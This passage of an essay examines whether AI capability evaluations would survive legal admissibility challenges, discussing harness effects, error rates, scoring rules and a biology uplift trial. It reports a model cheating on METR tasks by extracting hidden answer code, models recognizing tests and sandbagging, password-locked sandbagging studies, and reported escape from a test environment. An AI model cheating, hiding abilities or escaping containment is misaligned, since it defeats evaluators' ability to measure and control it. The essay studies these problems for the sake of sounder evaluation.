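|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra would score far above a 50 percent threshold at every setting with the provider adapter, but with the standard harness it would exceed the threshold only if the testers had chosen a high level of reasoning effort. The testers could not have learned from any confidence interval around the 38.6 percent score that the same model could score 98.4 percent.

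ARC Prize, the organization behind the games, publishes both results because the standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the provider adapter shows what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with an earlier model's 7.8 percent, although the lower score came from the standard harness. A lawyer comparing two evaluation reports could make the same mistake.

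The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows how much weak elicitation can lower a score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score rose to 38.3 percent. OpenAI wanted a better score and ran the comparison itself, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation.

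Even after more extensive elicitation, testers may not know whether they have reached the limit of a model's ability. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens of text per attempt at the network attack. The model was still making progress as it approached that cap, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. A failure under these conditions shows only that the model did not succeed within 100 million tokens.

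### How should testers score cheating?

The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in that harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

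METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Firearms researchers face a similar choice with inconclusive answers. If a developer had set its threshold at a 40-hour working week, the model would be below it under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so that estimate rules out very little.

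Each way of scoring cheating has a weakness. Counting it as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model may have been able to do the task without cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. Counting cheating as success gives credit for tricks that may work only in the test. In a cybersecurity evaluation, though, finding an unintended way into hidden files may be the ability that worries people.

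METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment may well be sound, but an expert defending it in court could not cite the time-horizon interval as its margin of error.

### Does the test match the real task?

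A model can pass a fair, correctly graded test and still lack the ability the threshold describes. AISI's simulated network had no one defending it, lacked common security tools, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but drew no conclusion about well-defended ones. If a developer's threshold referred to well-defended companies, treating a completed attack on the simulated network as proof that the model had met the threshold could be a false positive.

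A model's failure on a test can be just as misleading. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. In later testing by AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the model had changed, this does not prove that the earlier result was a false negative, but it does show that a reassuring result can quickly go out of date, even when the model's name stays the same.

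### Models that recognize a test

Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and may then perform below their ability. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. When a capability is dangerous, the worry is that a model will look weaker than it is. Firearms studies may have the opposite problem, because examiners who know they are being studied may look better than they are.

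The false negative rate is especially hard to know because a model that holds back gets the same low score as a model that lacks the ability. Averaging over more attempts won't fix this, because the model may hold back every time. Testers who can read the model's written reasoning may catch some cases, but they can't count the ones they miss.

### Nobody knows the right answer

Firearms researchers know which gun fired each test bullet. Evaluators of a new AI model, however, run the test because they don't know what the model can do, and they have no separate record to check the result against.

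If two evaluations both put a model below the threshold, they may share a weakness, such as poor elicitation. Their agreement is useful evidence, but comparing them won't reveal the error if both miss the same ability.

When a model completes a task without cheating, testers know it can do that task under those conditions. They have no comparable way to confirm that a model that fails a task is unable to do it.

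There are also too few models to estimate an error rate precisely. AISI's chart of the network attack covers nine. Even if the true abilities of all nine were known and the test had classified each one correctly, the upper confidence bound on its error rate would be 28 percent. That bound assumes the nine models are independent, but several come from the same company and probably share much of their training.

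### What people learn later

Evaluators sometimes learn after a test whether its result was accurate. Users may discover that a model can do more than its evaluation indicated, and other testers may find better ways to bring out its abilities. Testing with OpenAI's two settings showed that GPT-5.6 Sol's first score on the games was too low, and Epoch's audit showed that many mathematics scores were also too low.

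Events outside the laboratory can help too. Epoch found a sharp rise in reports of serious software vulnerabilities around the time Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. That fits AISI's finding that the model was good at attacking networks, although the rise may also reflect people looking harder for flaws. An analysis in the same Epoch newsletter found it unclear whether Mythos was ahead of the trend in discovering vulnerabilities, but considered it a big advance in exploiting them. PYMNTS also mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an incident provides evidence about a real company's defenses, which AISI could not get from its test on an undefended network.

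These checks are a reason to take evaluations seriously, but they mostly reveal abilities that a test missed. A year without incident after release doesn't show that a model was harmless, since its safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried to misuse it. Researchers and users also pay most attention to the best-known models, so other models are checked less.

A developer could still review its past decisions and count the models it had placed below a threshold that later evidence showed they had crossed. That would give a minimum number of false negatives but not the true rate, because some misses may never be discovered.

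## What would a capability evaluation need to survive a challenge?

A capability evaluation has the best chance of surviving a challenge if the evaluators claim no more than their test showed. A court today could probably admit an expert's statement that a model completed a particular simulated attack in 3 of 10 recorded attempts. A statement that a model is below a danger threshold is much harder to defend, because nobody knows how often evaluations miss models that are above it. Better records, rules set in advance and a second team would fix many other weaknesses, but the miss rate would still be hard to measure because there are so few frontier models to measure it on.

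### What opposing counsel would ask

Suppose a hacked company sues a developer, and the developer offers an evaluation to show that its model could not have carried out the attack. The company's lawyer would go through Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors one at a time.

| Requirement | What an evaluator can show now | What needs new work | What may be impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 702(a), help to the jury | The test resembles the disputed attack | Evidence that scores predict real-world results | Who or what caused the harm, from a test alone |
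| 702(b), sufficient data | Complete logs and enough attempts | Tasks chosen by outsiders | Results for every way of using the model |
| 702(c) and testing | What the model did in stated conditions | Trials on models with known abilities | Proof that nobody could bring out the ability |
| Peer review | A public protocol and report | Reviewers who rerun the test | Full publication of dangerous questions |
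| Error rate | The role of chance at the threshold | Miss rates on purpose-built models | A precise rate for new frontier models |
| Controlling standards | A written protocol and proof of compliance | An outside standard with specific minimums | One fixed standard for all future models |
| General acceptance | Acceptance of the statistics | Agreement on elicitation and thresholds | A field that doesn't need developers' permission to test |
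| 702(d), application | Same model version, tools and safeguards as in the dispute | Tests of how changes in tools affect the result | A repeat on a model that no longer exists |

No single factor is decisive, so a judge could admit an evaluation before anyone has done all the new work. But an expert who claims something from the last column risks having that testimony excluded.

### A claim no wider than the test

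The logs of AISI's simulated network attack are enough to show that the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. An expert who says the model can attack weakly defended networks in general needs evidence that the simulation resembles them. If she says it could have broken into the plaintiff's network, she also needs to know how that network was defended.

If the claim is that a model lacks an ability, the expert should report the chance that the test would have missed it. Suppose the danger threshold is a 10 percent success rate at some attack. A model exactly at the threshold would fail ten attempts in a row about a third of the time:

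0.9^10 = 35 percent

Ten failures are therefore weak grounds for placing a model below that threshold. Testers would need 29 attempts to bring the chance of a miss under 5 percent. They can calculate this chance before they start and report it with their verdict. The figure accounts only for bad luck, and weak prompting would make a miss more likely, but it would give the court a starting point.

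### Rules set in advance

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. A tester who chooses the scoring rule after seeing such results can therefore choose the conclusion. Before testing, testers should write a protocol that sets the threshold, the number of attempts, how to treat cheating and broken tasks, and when testing will stop, and register it somewhere that records the date.

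Elicitation is difficult to plan in advance because good testers improve their prompts and tools as they watch a model fail. A rigid plan could make the model look weaker than it is. Testers can instead experiment freely on practice tasks, then freeze the setup before they run the scored ones. Their report should say how many staff hours and how much computing went into the practice stage, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped, because a developer that wants a low score has a reason to stop early.

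### Complete logs

Three completed attacks in ten attempts mean much less if the testers made 100 attempts and reported the best ten. The logs should therefore include failed and abandoned runs, along with the harness, the settings and the exact model version. In its draft note to Rule 707, Furman's committee sensibly expects judges to review which records an AI system keeps and which it deletes, though the note would usually apply to an evaluation only by analogy.

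Details go missing even from careful public tests. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran three models on fourteen published benchmarks and compared the scores question by question. On one benchmark, the original test and the rerun followed the same recipe but used different questions, so they could not be compared. The paper also found empty and cut-off answers. Neither problem was visible in the overall scores.

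A developer may also retire or change a model before a case reaches trial. A developer that plans to rely on an evaluation should keep a working copy of the version it tested, so that the other side's expert can repeat the test. Dangerous test questions need not become public, because a court can let opposing experts see them under a protective order.

### A second team

A team that gets the same result when it repeats its own test has mostly shown that it is consistent. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) scored 2,160 customer-service conversations handled by AI agents. An AI judge repeated its own verdict 98.2 percent of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2 percent.

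Human reviewers confirmed that in 11 conversations the agent had made a change that the rules forbade, such as canceling a reservation. The judge passed at least 10 of them, and a stronger AI judge passed 6. When Im gave the stronger judge the written policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that agents had handled correctly.

This is one author's study of airline and retail tasks, so the percentages may not apply to dangerous capabilities. But AISI reports a similar problem from a joint exercise by several national institutes, where AI judges often disagreed with human annotators and could not yet reliably replace them.

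The second team should also gather its own evidence. *AgentStripes* (2026) compares the ratings that different panels gave to AI agents. It found that 13.2 percent of the ratings differed when only the panel changed, and 25.1 percent differed when the file of evidence changed as well. A reviewer who only rereads the first team's logs may therefore miss much of the disagreement. The first lesson the International Network of AI Safety Institutes drew from its pilot exercise was that small differences in method can greatly affect results.

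Few teams can do this work, and most need the developer's permission. Three members of the International Network ran the cybersecurity tests in its third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Abebe and colleagues' proposal to let the opposing side choose test inputs would also help. The company's expert could pick some of the tasks and try her own prompts, within limits both sides had agreed on.

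### A witness who can explain the test

The witness should be able to explain why the team chose its harness, how it set the scoring rule and what result would have changed its conclusion. Firearms examiners lost a challenge in Oregon largely because they could not state the standard they had applied. An evaluator doesn't have to explain how the model produces its answers, since the test measures only what the model can do. But if an AI model graded those answers, the evaluator should know how often that grader agrees with qualified people.

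### Do voluntary standards count?

AI evaluators can point to NIST's draft guide and the international network's best-practice document to meet the controlling-standards factor, but neither is compulsory. A team could still commit to following one before testing and let an outsider check that it complied, which would give a judge something to examine.

A written standard helps only if it is specific. A rule requiring "appropriate elicitation" would leave as much to the tester's judgment as "sufficient agreement" leaves to a firearms examiner's. A useful standard would set a minimum number of attempts and a minimum computing budget, and specify how to score cheating.

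California's law gives developers' frameworks legal force but lets each developer write its own. The audits that Illinois will require could help prove that testers followed their procedure, but not that the procedure is accurate. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) describes a similar gap in watermark detection, which lawmakers have written into regulation although its error rates are unstable and it has no controlling standards.

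### Building models with known abilities

Researchers can create test cases with known answers by training some models to perform a task well only when the prompt contains a password. They can use the password to confirm that a model has the ability. A team that doesn't know which models were trained this way then tries to identify them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such an exercise, run with AISI. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One group prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and gave the other three odd habits to mislead the testers. After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified one model correctly. They had identified one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. With permission to train the models and another 80 person-hours, they classified two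 of the five correctly.

These results suggest that detection is hard when someone is trying to defeat it, but they give very little information about the rate. One miss in two gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 99 percent. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of testers are too few to estimate detection rates.

Larger samples are possible if researchers include weaker models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for models that fail easy questions while passing hard ones. They set the cutoff so that it would wrongly flag 10 percent of 171 ordinary models. The check caught at least 80 percent of the models instructed to change their behavior on only some questions, but it mostly missed those that changed it throughout. The questions tested whether models refuse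 harmful requests, so the rates may differ for tests of ability.

Even an 80 percent detection rate leaves many false alarms when sandbagging is rare. If 50 of 1,000 models were sandbagging selectively, the check would flag 40 of them and 95 of the 950 honest ones, so only about 30 percent of the flagged models would be sandbagging.

Asking the model directly is no safer. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 questions about sandbagging to five ordinary models. Two falsely confessed, one on 3 questions and the other on 6.

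### Why 59 is a large number

Testers need 59 dangerous models to show a miss rate below 5 percent. To show a false positive rate below 5 percent, they need another 59 models that are truly below the threshold, with no false alarms.

Researchers could build 60 models with hidden abilities, but the models would not be independent if they came from a few originals. Both of the sandbagging models in the exercise by Taylor and colleagues came from one. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of models in each family and r is the correlation between errors in the same family. With three families of 20 and an invented correlation of 0.5, the 60 models are worth fewer than six:

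60 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 5.7

If the evaluation missed none of them, the upper bound on the miss rate would be roughly 41 percent, compared with just under 5 percent for 60 independent models.

Developers could also send the same models to several teams and keep each team's verdict secret from the others. If two teams disagree about whether a model is above the threshold, one must be wrong, so their average error rate on the models they tested is at least half their rate of disagreement. Two disagreements over ten models would mean an average error rate of at least 10 percent. But full agreement wouldn't prove that the error rate is low, even with many teams. Six teams testing the same ten models would produce 60 verdicts, but at most ten independent tests of whether their shared method works.

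Checking old verdicts against later evidence would be slow. Suppose evaluators judge 20 frontier models a year, and five of them are truly above the threshold. At five useful cases a year, collecting 59 would take almost 12 years, and the evaluation would have changed many times by then.

A less ambitious but more realistic target is to show that the miss rate is below 20 percent, which would require testing fourteen independent models above the threshold without missing any. A court might find that good enough for some purposes, though probably not for a claim that a model is safe to release.

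### A trial with laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) meets more of these demands than most evaluations do. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that used harmless materials to model how someone makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants access to either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

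If a developer offered this trial as evidence that its 2025 model gave novices no real help, the trial would withstand many of the usual objections. The researchers registered their main outcome before the work began. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Success depended largely on laboratory measurements rather than an examiner's opinion, and the analysis code is public.

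The company's lawyer would notice two late changes. After the trial, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They also replaced the planned statistical test because so few people had finished. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favor one side. The complete record of these decisions is a good answer to an objection that the changes came late.

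Low statistical power is a much bigger problem. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they actually saw, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 percent. A trial like this would therefore miss such an effect 64 percent of the time. If AI had no effect, it would correctly find no significant benefit at least 95 percent of the time. The finding is thus only about one and a half times as likely if AI is useless as if it doubles the odds:

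95% ÷ 64% = 1.5

People with AI completed the sequence 0.79 times as often as those without, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore could not rule out that AI more than doubled the completion rate, or that it cut the rate by three-quarters.

The company's lawyer could also point to results that favor her side. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant. But the researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 19 percent. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

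Other objections concern what the trial covered. Most participants were undergraduates, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same models. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. Participants with AI could switch between the three companies' models, so the result can't be attributed to any one developer's models. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped pay for the study and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

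A judge could reasonably admit the trial to show that researchers found no significant difference in completion among novices using mid-2025 models, but should exclude an opinion, based on this trial alone, that AI can't help people make viruses. A trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would need roughly 900 people, about six times as many as this one, and the models would be out of date again by the time it was finished.

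### How strict should courts be?

If courts demanded what PCAST demanded of firearms examiners, they would probably exclude every current evaluation that classifies a model as safe or dangerous. In a suit over harm, this would often favor the developer, because the injured party has to prove its case. Courts could still admit a developer's own alarming findings against it as its own statements, so a strict rule would also give developers a reason not to look for or publish alarming results.

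A strict standard also costs money to meet. According to National Law Review, critics of Rule 707 feared an "uneven playing field" between parties who can afford technical experts and those who can't, and others expected lawyers to use challenges under the rule to cause delay.

The case for strictness is that when courts admitted fingerprints without an error rate, examiners had little reason to measure one. After PCAST's criticism, the FBI paid for a second large study of firearms examiners. Developers might likewise pay for better tests if courts refused to admit results from the current ones. But evaluators can't enlarge their sample by ordering 59 new frontier models, the way the FBI could by buying more guns and firing more bullets.

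Supporters of a looser rule can point out that *Daubert* refers to a "known or potential" rate of error, so an evaluator without a measured rate could estimate one from the chance of a miss at the threshold, known faults in the answer key and results on purpose-built models. This reading is fair but open to abuse. In *Havvard*, the government's claim that fingerprinting has an error rate of zero was also a kind of potential rate, because it assumed an examiner who never makes a mistake. An estimate deserves weight only if its parts come from measurements and the expert lists the sources of error she left out.

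They can also argue that any measured rate will soon be out of date. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) notes that changes in a model over time can alter an AI tool's error rate. With capability evaluations, the models being tested change as well as the tools. This is a strong objection to waiting for a perfect rate before deciding whether to allow a release. It is weaker in a damages suit, which concerns a particular past model. If someone misused a 2025 model, a sound 2025 test of that model is still the right evidence in 2028. Researchers could also keep a set of purpose-built models and run each new version of an evaluation on them, instead of starting again each time.

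Courts should be stricter about negative findings than positive ones, because logs can show that a model did a dangerous task but not that it was unable to do one. An expert whose test has no measured miss rate should not tell a jury that the model was below the threshold. She could say that her team found no sign of the ability, if she also says how many attempts the team made and how likely a model at the threshold would have been to fail them all.
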